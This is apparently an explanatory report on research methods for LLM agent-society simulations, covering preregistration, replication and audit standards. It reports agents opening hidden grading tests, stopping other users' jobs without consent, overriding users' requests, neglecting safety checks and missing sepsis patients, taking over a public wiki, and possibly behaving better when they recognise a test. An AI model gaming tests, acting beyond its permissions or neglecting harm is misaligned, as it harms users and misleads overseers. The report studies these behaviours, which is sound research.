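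Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured the problem in studies that use models in place of survey respondents. The human data came from 85 people who completed two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Their answers to the two correlated at 0.26, on a scale from −1 to 1. Cummins then had nine models imitate the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying the randomness setting, the personal details in the prompt, and whether the questions came together or separately.

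The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The version closest to the human figure used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24. With everything else the same, a temperature of 0.5 gave 0.00 and 1.5 gave −0.18. Some of this spread is sampling error, because 85 respondents is a small sample. Chance alone would spread that many correlations over roughly −0.1 to 0.5, so the choices made a real difference, though a smaller one than the full range suggests. The human figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.45.

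Cummins also re-examined a well-known 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, which tested whether a model could reproduce the pattern of associations among Americans' political answers. Their simulated pattern correlated at 0.72 with the human one. Across the 53 versions that gave Cummins usable results, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. All the versions were defensible, so a researcher could have honestly reported either a weak match or a strong one.

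Choosing the version that best matches known human data may not solve the problem. Cummins split the 85 people into two halves and picked the version that came closest on the first half, where it gave 0.169 and the people gave 0.165. On the second half, the same version gave −0.02 and the people gave 0.357. The procedure worked much better on the political data, which had 500 respondents. A good match is therefore weak evidence until the researcher has tested the version on data that wasn't used to choose it.

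Cummins warns against assuming that these results carry over to simulations of interacting agents, where the choices are different. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, has since tested agents that play games with one another, using twelve models and 9,115 runs. Changes to what the agents were told, such as their persona, or to settings such as temperature, shifted their behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes that kept the information the same did so in 8 of 71. In one of those eight, swapping the order of two options reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Researchers who simulate agent societies therefore have many ways to search for a result, though mostly through choices of content that a careful reader could question.

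### From the study to the headline

Selective reporting continues after a study ends. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014), at Cardiff University, compared 462 press releases about health research from 20 British universities with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration.

| Exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories, if the release had it | News stories, if it didn't |
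|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A causal claim from a mere correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A claim about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The last row is the closest to agent societies, where the leap is from findings about software agents to claims about people or AI systems at work. The comparison doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, since journalists might have exaggerated the same findings anyway. But the gap is large, which suggests that much of what looks like careless journalism starts with the institution that did the research. Exaggerated releases got little or no extra coverage, so the universities gained nothing obvious from them.

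Karolinska Institutet announced SCORE's findings in a 2026 press release headlined *Half of social science results cannot be replicated*. The headline left out that the researchers had reported a range from 28.6% to 74.8% and had retested only positive results. "Cannot" is also too strong, because one failed attempt doesn't show that every attempt would fail.

Many agent-society studies reach reporters as company reports or preprints, which are papers posted online before any journal has reviewed them. Alice Fleerackers and colleagues (2021) studied news coverage of preprints early in the COVID-19 pandemic and found that only about half of the stories signalled that the research was uncertain. Readers should know when nobody outside the team has checked a study, but peer review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. All 100 papers that the Open Science Collaboration tested had passed it. Reviewers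 usually see only the finished paper, so they can't notice runs that were left out of it.

### Fixing the test in advance

*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses, measures and analysis, with a date stamp, before collecting the data. Readers can then see which results the researchers predicted and which they noticed afterwards, though researchers are still free to look at other things. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the outcome, so it can't favor positive results.

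Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary hypothesis-testing papers. The results supported each paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of this gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, including other people's findings that they want to retest. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a 96% success rate would require psychologists to be right almost every time and their experiments to detect almost every real effect.

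Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) made a similar comparison in medicine, using large heart disease trials funded by one American agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registering trials in advance became standard, 17 found that the treatment worked, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Treatments and standards of care also changed over those years, so registration may not be the only reason for the drop.

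For experiments with agents, Vaccaro proposes a form on which researchers list the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, and the rule for handling refusals and unreadable answers. If a language model will do the coding, they list its version and prompt too. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Readers should know that the published prompt may have been chosen from fifteen because of its results, though trying that many isn't misconduct.

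### Agent studies that registered a plan

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) is the best example of fixing the test in advance. The researchers studied teams of up to 16 coding agents in 1,902 runs. They stated eight hypotheses beforehand and fully preregistered both the prediction and the test for six of them. They found that naming an agent as coordinator did not reliably increase success. Without preregistration, they might have looked for a more exciting result and left this one out. They also disclose that they did not follow their own rule for adding runs to some conditions.

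The study's most striking behaviour was not part of its plan. A check after the main experiment found that agents had opened the hidden tests that graded their work in 234 runs, although no prompt had mentioned looking for them. Destefanis and Aste then did 244 more runs with decoy files in place of the real ones, and agents opened the decoy tests in 80% of them. The new runs also reproduced the finding about coordinators, but not an odd result from one condition, in which teams without a coordinator had done better.

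They had also collected part of the data twice, with identical prompts and the same model version. On a task where each agent handled its own step in a chain, the number of messages agents sent did not differ significantly between the two collections in any of 27 conditions. On a task where agents had to piece together a shared specification, it differed significantly in 13 of 27. In one condition, teams sent an average of 31.4 messages per run in one collection and 2.0 in the other.

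Something that nobody recorded probably differed between the two collections. Destefanis and Aste conclude that any one run is a single sample from a wide distribution, which is true but doesn't fully explain the result. If both collections had drawn independent runs from the same distribution, a corrected test would rarely find a difference, however wide the distribution was. The collections are labelled "solo" and "peer" in the released data, and agents in this experiment did read files outside their own folders, so it is worth checking whether they could see those labels. Ten runs collected together may share a hidden cause, so it helps to repeat an experiment on another occasion as well as to add runs.

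Other teams registered plans with varying strictness. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), on groups of agents with a hidden leader, has a registration dated 15 March 2026, the day after the researchers finished collecting the first part of the data and while they were still collecting the second. They openly call the registration "partially retrospective" and say they fixed their hypotheses before analysing anything. Even if they did, a researcher can read agents' conversations as soon as they appear and get ideas from them without running any statistical tests.

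*Alignment Backfire* (2026) separates exploratory from confirmatory work more clearly. Its first study of safety instructions in groups of agents was exploratory, and the researchers registered plans for the next three. They registered the second study's plan between its exploratory and confirmatory stages. They documented two updates to the fourth study's plan because they had to substitute other models, which will be a common problem for anyone who plans months ahead.

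*Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of agents that give in to a majority, set aside part of its data for the final test. For each model, the researchers made all their choices using the rest, the development data, and saved those choices in a file before the test runs. They changed some rules between models, but they based each change only on the new model's development data and recorded it. This protects against tuning the analysis to the test, if the file's date can be trusted. A date stamp from an outside registry is stronger evidence than one from a computer the researchers control.

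Bin Tareaf posted the plan on a public registry's website at 07:02 on 15 August 2026, about three hours before the first run in the released data began at 10:05. That is early enough to count as advance notice, but the times don't show what happened before 07:02. The plan set how close the agents had to come to the human results, but Bin Tareaf acknowledges in the paper that the scale later used to grade the claims was not part of it.

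This study also shows a limit of registration, because the plan made the result credible but the right explanation came from an unplanned check. In its version of the naming game, ten of twelve models reached agreement in most runs, seemingly without negotiating. A later look at the transcripts suggested that the agents might be relying on the order of the names, which was the same for all of them. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list. Seven of eight models still reached agreement in every run, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, and negotiation reappeared. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the names in the original experiment, so the new result supports their finding that conventions form.

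### The lake that kept collapsing

The clearest case of an outside team repeating a study of an agent society involves GovSim, a simulation of shared resources that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its best-known version, five agents fish in one lake:

1. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Each agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. The software reveals all the catches, and the agents discuss them.
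3. The remaining fish double, up to a maximum of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses and the game ends.
4. A group succeeds if the lake survives for 12 months.

Each agent can safely catch 10 tons a month, since the remaining 50 tons double to 100. Piatti and colleagues found that all but the most powerful models failed to share their resources sustainably. Even the best model's groups survived in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when the researchers added a reminder of what would happen if everyone took too much.

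Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) at the University of Amsterdam tested both findings in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. They had to repair the published software before it would run, and had the resources for only the lake scenario and three runs per set-up. Their results matched the original for all eight models they retested. Groups running on GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o kept fish in the lake for 12 months in every run, and the six others emptied it within two. With the reminder, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 groups also lasted the full year. Three runs are few, but they are enough to distinguish groups that last 12 months from groups that last one or two.

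The team then changed the story and kept the mathematics. Five housemates had to remove rubbish before it made their home unlivable. The team tried eleven models in both versions. Three had kept the lake alive in every run, and eight kept the house livable in every run. The housemates often discussed taking turns, which the fishers hadn't done. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the agents were more willing to act to avoid a loss, and that the models had learned from human text that people share chores.

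The original result was reproduced, but its broader interpretation did not hold up. Piatti and colleagues had suggested that weaker models fail because they can't foresee the long-term effects of greed. If the two versions are as equivalent as the Amsterdam team believes, those models can manage the same dynamics when the task is familiar enough. An exact repeat would have supported the headline "small AI models can't cooperate", but replacing the fish with rubbish would have contradicted it.

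Even this careful study reports some results inconsistently. Curvo and colleagues write that they ran their new experiments five times per model, but they report a survival rate of 0.3 for one model in the rubbish version. Five runs can give 0.2 or 0.4 but not 0.3, which is what one success in three runs would round to. They also write that all but two models kept the house livable for the full year, but their table shows a third model that failed in most runs. A public list of runs would clear this up.

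### Does registration get in the way?

Many of the best discoveries about language models came from people exploring without a hypothesis. Requiring one in advance could discourage this, and nobody could have registered a prediction about Mira. Vaccaro replies that researchers may explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory and test the important ones again. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) do this labelling well in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, where they call their simulation of the market for AI tests a "hypothesis generator". They use rule-based versions for statistics, because those take little compute to repeat, and read the few language-model runs mainly for the agents' reasoning.

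Taillandier and colleagues set a higher bar even for exploration, requiring that the simulation's broad pattern hold across seeds, paraphrased prompts and different models, and that some evidence could prove it wrong. This seems too strict for a first report of something odd, but it is reasonable for a hypothesis that other people will spend money on testing.

The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone who doubts the result can run it again. Vaccaro answers that low cost also makes it easier to search for a result. Both are right, because rerunning the same prompt will reveal that a result was a fluke of one run, but not that it depends on that particular prompt.

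The same distinction helps answer the most serious objection, that researchers can run a secret pilot and then register the version they already know will succeed. Suppose a team secretly tries 20 wordings, none of which has any real effect, and registers the one that looked best. In new runs, that wording has only the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, so the secret search gains the team almost nothing. If the wording does have an effect, the new runs will confirm it, and the claim is true for that wording. The team can still hide the 19 wordings that don't work and write as if the result applied to agents in general.

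The remedy is to test on something the pilot could not have included. Drawing new random seeds from a public lottery after the registration date would prevent a team from reusing its favourite runs. It wouldn't protect against a hand-picked prompt, so an outsider would also have to write new wordings after registration. A prediction about a company's next model is better still, because nobody outside the company can have tried that model.

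A public *run register* would make missing runs visible. Whenever a run starts, the harness would send the run's number, date and a fingerprint of its prompts and settings to an outside server. If a paper covers runs 3, 8 and 11, readers can ask what happened in the others. A team could still hide its pilots by switching off the reporting. But omitting runs, which is now normal and invisible, would then require deliberate deception. Fewer people are willing to do that, and the model provider's bills could expose it.

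Publishing the code is useful, but it is a poor substitute for disclosing what was left out and fixing the test in advance. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave AI agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social-science papers, without the original code or results. The agents could largely recover the published findings, and some of their failures arose because the papers had left out necessary details. Checking the analysis that researchers report is therefore becoming easier, but neither people nor agents can use published code to check what the researchers tried and abandoned.

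Finally, once a company retires a model, nobody can repeat an experiment on it exactly. Researchers can avoid this by using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and store. Bin Tareaf ran all twelve models on a single consumer graphics card, so an archived copy of each would let others repeat the study years from now. But models small enough for such a card are weaker than those that companies deploy. A team making a claim about a leading commercial model could also run the same town on an archived open model. Others could then check the set-up on the open model after the commercial one is retired, and recheck the coding of the commercial runs from their saved logs.

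## What can a simulated society tell us about real AI systems or real people?

Even a preregistered result with sound labels comes from an artificial world. *External validity* is whether a result holds outside the setting in which researchers found it, and for an agent society this depends on whether the claim is about people or AI systems. If agents stand in for people, both the participants and their surroundings are substitutes, whereas in a study of how AI systems behave, the participants are real and only the surroundings are simulated. A simulated town can therefore be a poor model of human society and still be a fair test of the language models in it.

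### The case for simulating people

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that researchers could use data from language models as if it came from human participants. They list five obstacles and consider all of them tractable.

| Problem | What goes wrong | A proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Answers vary less than people's do | Put long interviews with real people into the prompts |
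| Bias | Answers misrepresent particular groups | Convey a person's background indirectly, through many details |
| Sycophancy | Answers are too agreeable | Ask the model to predict what people would do, not to play one of them |
| Alienness | Humanlike answers come from unhumanlike processes | Study the model's internal workings |
| Generalisation | Accuracy drops in unfamiliar situations | Test predictions on data that nobody has published |

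A simple game shows the diversity problem. Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points, plus 20 more for naming exactly one less than the other player. Language models almost always named 19 or 20. People's choices varied much more, with a median of 17.

The evidence that language models can predict people's responses is stronger than critics often admit. Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the average effects in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. After an adjustment for measurement error, its predictions correlated at 0.91 with the real effects, compared with 0.84 for predictions by laypeople. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83% of the variation, not 91% as Anthis and colleagues write. In another study, Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville project, and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript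 to an agent. The agents predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false alarm. They don't claim that simulations can replace human studies yet. They also point out that Hewitt's team did not report how well GPT-4 did on the experiments that people found hard to predict, which are the ones a scientist would learn most from.

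### From one respondent to a society

In all these successes, each simulated person answered alone. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews studies in which agents interact, so it leaves out the 1,052 interview-based agents, which don't. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Evidence that agents answer accurately alone doesn't show that 1,052 of them would accurately simulate a town if they interacted.

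The review covers 35 studies found by March 2025 that used interacting agents to reproduce human social behaviour. Fifteen relied only on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the agents seemed believable. Twenty-two used such checks as their main evidence. Most of the 35 reported a single run. One person classified all the studies, so a second coder might get slightly different counts.

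Larooij and Törnberg propose, as a minimal standard, that researchers check the mechanism or outcome their simulation is meant to explain, compare it with data from people, and repeat the runs. For example, showing that agents write like real users is little evidence that a simulation correctly captures how a feed affects sharing.

They blame the single runs partly on cost. A simulation of 100 agents that each interact ten times in each of 100 steps needs 100,000 calls to a model. They estimate that this would cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a stronger one, at June 2025 prices. They then estimate $500,000 for 1,000 runs on the stronger model, but 1,000 times $100 is $100,000. Thirty runs on the cheapest model would cost $150, so cost hardly explains running a simulation of that size only once.

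A lack of diversity is also a bigger problem for a society than for a survey. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom joins a riot once enough others have. One person will riot alone, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If everyone instead needed the average number of rioters, 49.5, nobody would start. A model that gets the average person right but makes everyone alike can therefore be completely wrong about what the crowd will do. A 2026 review cited by Dave and colleagues found that most studies that measured variation among simulated people reported less of it than among real people, so this problem has persisted through several generations of models.

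The main dispute is over how much improvements in AI models will help. Anthis and colleagues expect them to reduce all five problems. Larooij and Törnberg reply that researchers have traditionally trusted a simulation either because it matches data closely or because it is simple enough to understand. Simulations with language models are too complicated to understand in this way, and they have rarely been shown to match data closely. A more capable model would not make them simpler, but it might make them match data better. Researchers could test this by registering predictions of a group's behaviour before anyone collects the human data. Anthis and colleagues had not seen any preregistration of this kind for simulated people, whether or not the simulated people interacted.

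### A social network of 500 agents

The best-known simulation by the two Amsterdam researchers is a good test of their own standard. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a social network for 500 agents with profiles based on a large survey of American voters. At each of 10,000 steps, the software picked an agent, which could post about a news item, repost something or follow another user. The agents sorted themselves into political camps, a few users collected most of the followers, and users with more partisan profiles were slightly more popular. Six proposed reforms did little to help or made something else worse.

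*Science* covered the study under the headline *Don't blame the algorithms for online polarization* (Richter, 2025). The Week's *What an all-bot social network tells us about social media* reported that the findings "didn't speak well of us", although no people took part in the simulation.

Larooij and Törnberg write in their discussion that the problems arose without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation. But in the basic version, the software filled half of every timeline with popular posts by people the user didn't follow, which it chose on the basis of reposts. One of the six reforms replaced these with the newest posts, and that version tests the headline more fairly.

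| Measure | Popular posts promoted | Newest posts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Follows within the same political group | About 92% | No lower |
| Inequality of followers (0 = equal, 1 = one user has them all) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Followers of the most popular user | 203 | 56 |
| Correlation between partisanship and followers | 0.11 | Higher |

So the camps didn't depend on the ranking, but much of the inequality did. The summary in *Science*, that echo chambers and extreme voices "always emerged", fits these results better than the paper's own discussion does. But "always" is too strong for the extreme voices, because the correlation between partisanship and followers was only 0.01 in one of the five basic runs. Even the average correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the differences in popularity.

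The word "polarization" is a further stretch. All three problems concern who followed and reposted whom. None of the measures shows opinions moving apart.

By the standard in their review, Larooij and Törnberg did fairly well on robustness, with five runs per version and a repeat of the basic version on two other models. They did worse on comparison with people, where they checked that the network showed patterns familiar from the literature. Their review classes this method as mostly subjective and especially open to data leakage. It also warns that models asked to play members of a group tend to exaggerate its stereotypes. A model told that it is a Republican may therefore avoid Democrats more than a real Republican would, which may partly explain the 92%. The researchers fairly describe their findings as a starting point for further inquiry.

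Evidence from people supports part of the headline. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't become measurably less polarised. Because the experiment changed the feed for only some users, it couldn't show what would happen if a whole platform switched and its users formed new connections under the new feed. This is the kind of question people are most tempted to answer with a simulation, but there is no human result to check the simulation against.

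Some results from simulated societies can be checked against studies of real people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a team that included researchers from Meta tested ways to interest 13,835 simulated users in verified news. Adding news to the feed increased engagement, as it had in a comparable study of people, and the increase was similar relative to the amount of news added. Moving news to the top of the feed worked best, but the team didn't compare that result with data from people. The most useful recommendation is therefore still a prediction, though a platform could easily test it.

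Li and Tao give a general reason for caution about such results. Many different decision rules can produce equally plausible text, so a convincing transcript can't show which rule an agent follows or what it would do if the incentives changed. They also argue that a society is more than agents talking, because feeds, prices, voting rules and penalties shape what people see and can do. In the 500-agent network, for example, changing the feed cut the largest following by nearly three-quarters, even though both versions used the same kind of agents. Researchers who simulate only the conversation can't properly test a policy that works through exposure or enforcement, because they can only tell the agents about it in a prompt.

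### From a virtual town to a workplace

A simulation whose agents don't resemble people can still support a claim about AI systems, but only if its setting resembles the one where those systems are used. Emergence World differs in several ways from the settings in which companies deploy agents. The comparison below uses a test from *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) in which agents share a computing budget.

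| Feature | Emergence World | Shared computing budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | More than 120, including theft and arson | Submit, resize, stop and cancel jobs; send messages |
| Incentives | Agents without energy died, and punching could raise influence | Users wanted more work done than the budget allowed |
| Framing | Characters with secrets to uncover | Assistants acting for named users |
| Models | Mostly cheap models from early 2026 | Stronger, newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
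| Oversight | Votes by other agents | Each user's instructions at the start |

A simulated town is most informative about a workplace when the behaviour depends on something the two share. Both settings in the table have a scarce resource that one agent can deprive another of. But the Grok town also had a job description that recommended "physical confrontations", which has no equivalent in an office, so the fights there are a poor guide to how Grok would behave in office work.

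Paliskara and colleagues also simulated their clinic, computing cluster and food orders, and deliberately made resources scarce. But their tests are better evidence about deployment because the tools and tasks resemble those of real products, the researchers ran most scenarios 20 times per set-up, and they compared teams of agents to a single agent doing the same work.

### Teams that stop checking

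*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares the safety of choices made by a team of agents and by a single agent running on the same model. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program.

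The instructions required a program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, so even a program that treated nobody else would cost (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. Agents therefore had to exceed the cost limit or risk deaths by missing more sepsis cases.

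Teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent did, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers attribute the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they noticed missed patients. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. When the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

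That analysis may be biased, because the LLM judge that labelled these behaviours had information about how each run ended. It had to quote evidence for every label, but the information that many patients were missed could still have made it more likely to label behaviour as neglect. Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments with the team's organisation are more convincing. Putting one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, together with a written safety specification, brought teams back to the level of a single agent on this task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not do so reliably.

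The researchers treat the single agent's choice as the right one. This is a value judgement, because the instructions also asked for low costs. They tested only Claude models. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well on a second task, a news recommender.

### Agents that work for different people

Srinivasan's agents shared a goal, but Paliskara and colleagues gave each agent its own user and compared such teams with a *coordinator*, a single agent that served everyone. When 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget, a coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't.

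Much of the trouble came from agents doing too little. As teams with Claude Sonnet 5 grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Emergence World had a similar but less publicised result. Its GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but all died within a week.

GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, with averages ranging from 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. The Claude result is consistent with the peaceful Claude town, but the GPT agents interfered more than the two crimes by OpenAI's models would have suggested. A company's name is therefore a weak basis for predicting how its next model will behave in a different setting.

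In another test, agents arranged a shared food order or a booking, and one user had a special request. In 65% to 77% of team episodes, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request. The cause was often a late message rather than defiance. Other agents had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the request reached that agent's input in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. Messages arrived while the agent was busy, and it checked out without seeing them.

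The researchers then reran the failed orders with possible remedies. When only a designated leader could check out, 47% of the failed Opus 5 orders met the request, compared with 46% when the researchers reran the same episodes unchanged. Without that comparison, readers would have credited the leader rule with improvements that were due to chance. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%.

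Instructions mattered here as much as in virtual towns. In a clinic where agents booked urgent patients, adding three instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%. These results show how particular teams fail under particular rules, not that teams of agents must fail.

### Which dramatic findings have counterparts?

| Report from a simulated town | Closest result in the two team studies | Important difference |
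|---|---|---|
| Agents steal | Agents stop other users' jobs without consent | The group usually achieved more in episodes where this happened |
| Agents lie | Claude agents make unsupported claims about people in over half of team episodes | The researchers did not establish that the agents knew better |
| Agents ignore rules | Agents override a user's request | Many orders went out before the request had arrived |
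| Peaceful agents turn bad in company | Teams make less safe choices than one agent | All the agents ran on one model, and the problem was neglect, not imitation |
| Arson, religion, romance, self-deletion | None | Neither study gave agents the occasion for them |

The second row depends on another Claude model's judgement, which the researchers did not check against human judgement. The last row is weak evidence of how likely such behaviour is, because a food order gives an agent few opportunities to found a church. The counterparts are generally less dramatic than the headlines, but a hospital should worry more about an agent that assumes a colleague has tested the program than about a romance between two chatbots.

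### A quiet town is not a safe one

If a simulated agent committed arson because its assigned role called for it, the arson is not good evidence that AI systems are dangerous, but that doesn't show they are safe. A flawed simulation is equally poor evidence for either conclusion. A simulation that gives agents no means of sabotage will record none, and models that recognise they are being tested may behave better than they would in real use.

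One verified incident is enough to show that AI agents can cause harm outside a simulation, but it doesn't show how often they will. Paliskara and colleagues cite two from 2026, in which OpenAI's agents took over a public German wiki and caused what became known as the Hugging Face incident, named after the company that hosts AI models. Live projects such as AI Village can't show how often agents will cause harm either, because nobody can rerun them.

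A reassuring result needs as much testing as an alarming one. In the sepsis task, teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 were almost as safe as a single agent, while teams running on Mythos Preview were far less safe. Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents build the news recommender, where the danger was misinformation. In that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and a single agent of the five models, at 3 points, while Sonnet 4.6 was among those with gaps of 12 to 17. A company that had tested Sonnet 4.6 only on sepsis would have concluded that it was harmless to use in a team.

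## What would a credible study do?

A study of an agent society should have to do more to support a broader claim. One complete log can show that an agent once voted for its own deletion, but even a thousand logs from the same virtual town wouldn't show how a bank should supervise its agents. In this table, each row adds to the requirements in the rows above it.

| Claim | What the study needs |
|---|---|
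| This can happen | One complete log, the prompts and tools, and a check that the model chose the action |
| This model tends to do it | About 30 runs spread over several wordings, and a counting rule fixed in advance |
| It happens for a particular reason | Runs without the supposed cause, and a control in which the agents don't interact |
| Companies or governments should act on it | Tests in a faithful copy of the real setting, several models, and a repeat by an independent team |

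Ye and colleagues propose a scale with a stricter lowest level, where even an exploratory study must show that its result doesn't come from a single prompt, seed or model. Taillandier and colleagues make a similar demand. Both requirements suit a hypothesis better than a bare report that something happened.

Researchers may currently document their work less fully when more depends on it. *ODD+LLM* scored 28 published simulations from 0 to 2 on how fully they described their main call to a language model. Studies that drew conclusions about policy averaged 0.72, while those that made claims about mechanisms averaged 1.00. The gap is weak evidence because one person did the scoring and the policy studies tended to have more complicated designs. Still, the scores give no sign that policy studies are better documented.

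### TRAILS and its audit card

TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations) lists what researchers could change to test a claim. It comes from the team that changed the layout of a persona and saw cooperation collapse. Eight entries concern the simulated system: the model, the agents' characters, their reasoning, their memory, the rules of interaction, any interventions, the environment and the population. Five more concern how the harness presents that system to the model: layout, the order and placement of instructions, wording, the format of past events, and the order of interactions.

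Nobody can test all thirteen for every claim. Ye and colleagues therefore add a Social Simulation Audit Card with five steps:

1. State the claim, its purpose, and what must stay the same for it to survive. A claim might need only the direction of an effect to hold, or also its size.
2. List the changes to test, and decide whether each has a counterpart in the social world. Scarce energy does, but bullet points don't.
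3. Register the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and the amount of change that the claim can tolerate, before looking at the results.
4. Report how much each change altered the result, and how uncertain that figure is.
5. Give one of four verdicts, limited to the conditions tested.

The examples below apply the verdicts to an imaginary claim that a model's agents fight.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
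|---|---|---|
| Robust | The claim survives every change tested, with enough runs to tell | They fight under every wording and in every kind of town tested |
| Scope-limited | It holds only under some social conditions | They fight only when energy is scarce |
| Implementation-sensitive | It depends on a choice with no social meaning | They fight only when the prompt has bullet points |
| Inconclusive | The tests or runs are too few to tell | Three runs gave three different results |

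When the team applied the card to its own work, it judged the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably to be implementation-sensitive. It judged the claim that the simulated social network produced echo chambers to be inconclusive, because the researchers had not specified how much same-side interaction makes an echo chamber. In May, Ye and colleagues had set the threshold at half of all interactions and judged the same kind of claim to be scope-limited. The third step is the most important because a team that sets its threshold after seeing the data can choose its verdict.

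The card audits the simulation but not the measurement, so an LLM judge that mislabels accusations as lies could go unnoticed. It also doesn't test whether agents behave like people, which Ye and colleagues treat as a separate question. None of the four verdicts fits a claim that fails under every condition, and the card has no entry for prompts that the researchers tried and abandoned.

### ODD+LLM

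Outsiders can audit a simulation only if they know what the researchers built. Since 2006, modellers have described conventional simulations with the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), a standard set of headings meant to let others rebuild the model. The Submodels heading covers the rules behind the agents' behaviour, such as the share of similar neighbours that an agent in Schelling's segregation model needs to stay put. A language-model agent's behaviour depends instead on the text that the harness assembles and on how the software turns the model's reply into an action, and ODD has no heading for either.

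The extension proposed in *ODD+LLM*, by three researchers at Amazon Web Services, keeps the old headings and adds five blocks.

| Block | What researchers write down | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| A. Cognitive architecture | What agents remember, how the harness retrieves it, which actions and tools they have, and who can read their messages | 9 |
| B. Identity | The source and exact text of the characters, how they differ, and whether they change | 6 |
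| C. Inference configuration | The exact version, provider, access date and settings of every model, including any judge | 2, plus 6 per model role |
| D. Behavioural submodel | The exact prompt, the order of its parts, what the harness cuts when the text gets too long, how software reads the reply, and what happens when it can't | 2, plus 15 per kind of call |
| E. Validation | The number of runs, the unit for measuring variation, tests of other wordings, controls, and comparisons with people | 10 |

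Block D takes the place of the missing equations. The naming game shows how easily such details get lost. The original instructions told the model to answer as an outside observer predicting a player's choice. When the Amazon team kept that framing, only 35% of its runs settled on the letter M, whereas every rerun with first-person instructions did. Someone who overlooked that one phrase in the paper would have built a different society. The team used a newer model than the original researchers did, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the original model.

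Across the 28 simulations, 77% of the scores for how fully the papers described building prompts and handling replies were below the mark for a full description. No paper fully specified its main call, and 93% didn't report how often the software failed to read a reply. That figure can be easy to report, as the Amazon team showed by listing 127 failures in about 32,000 calls.

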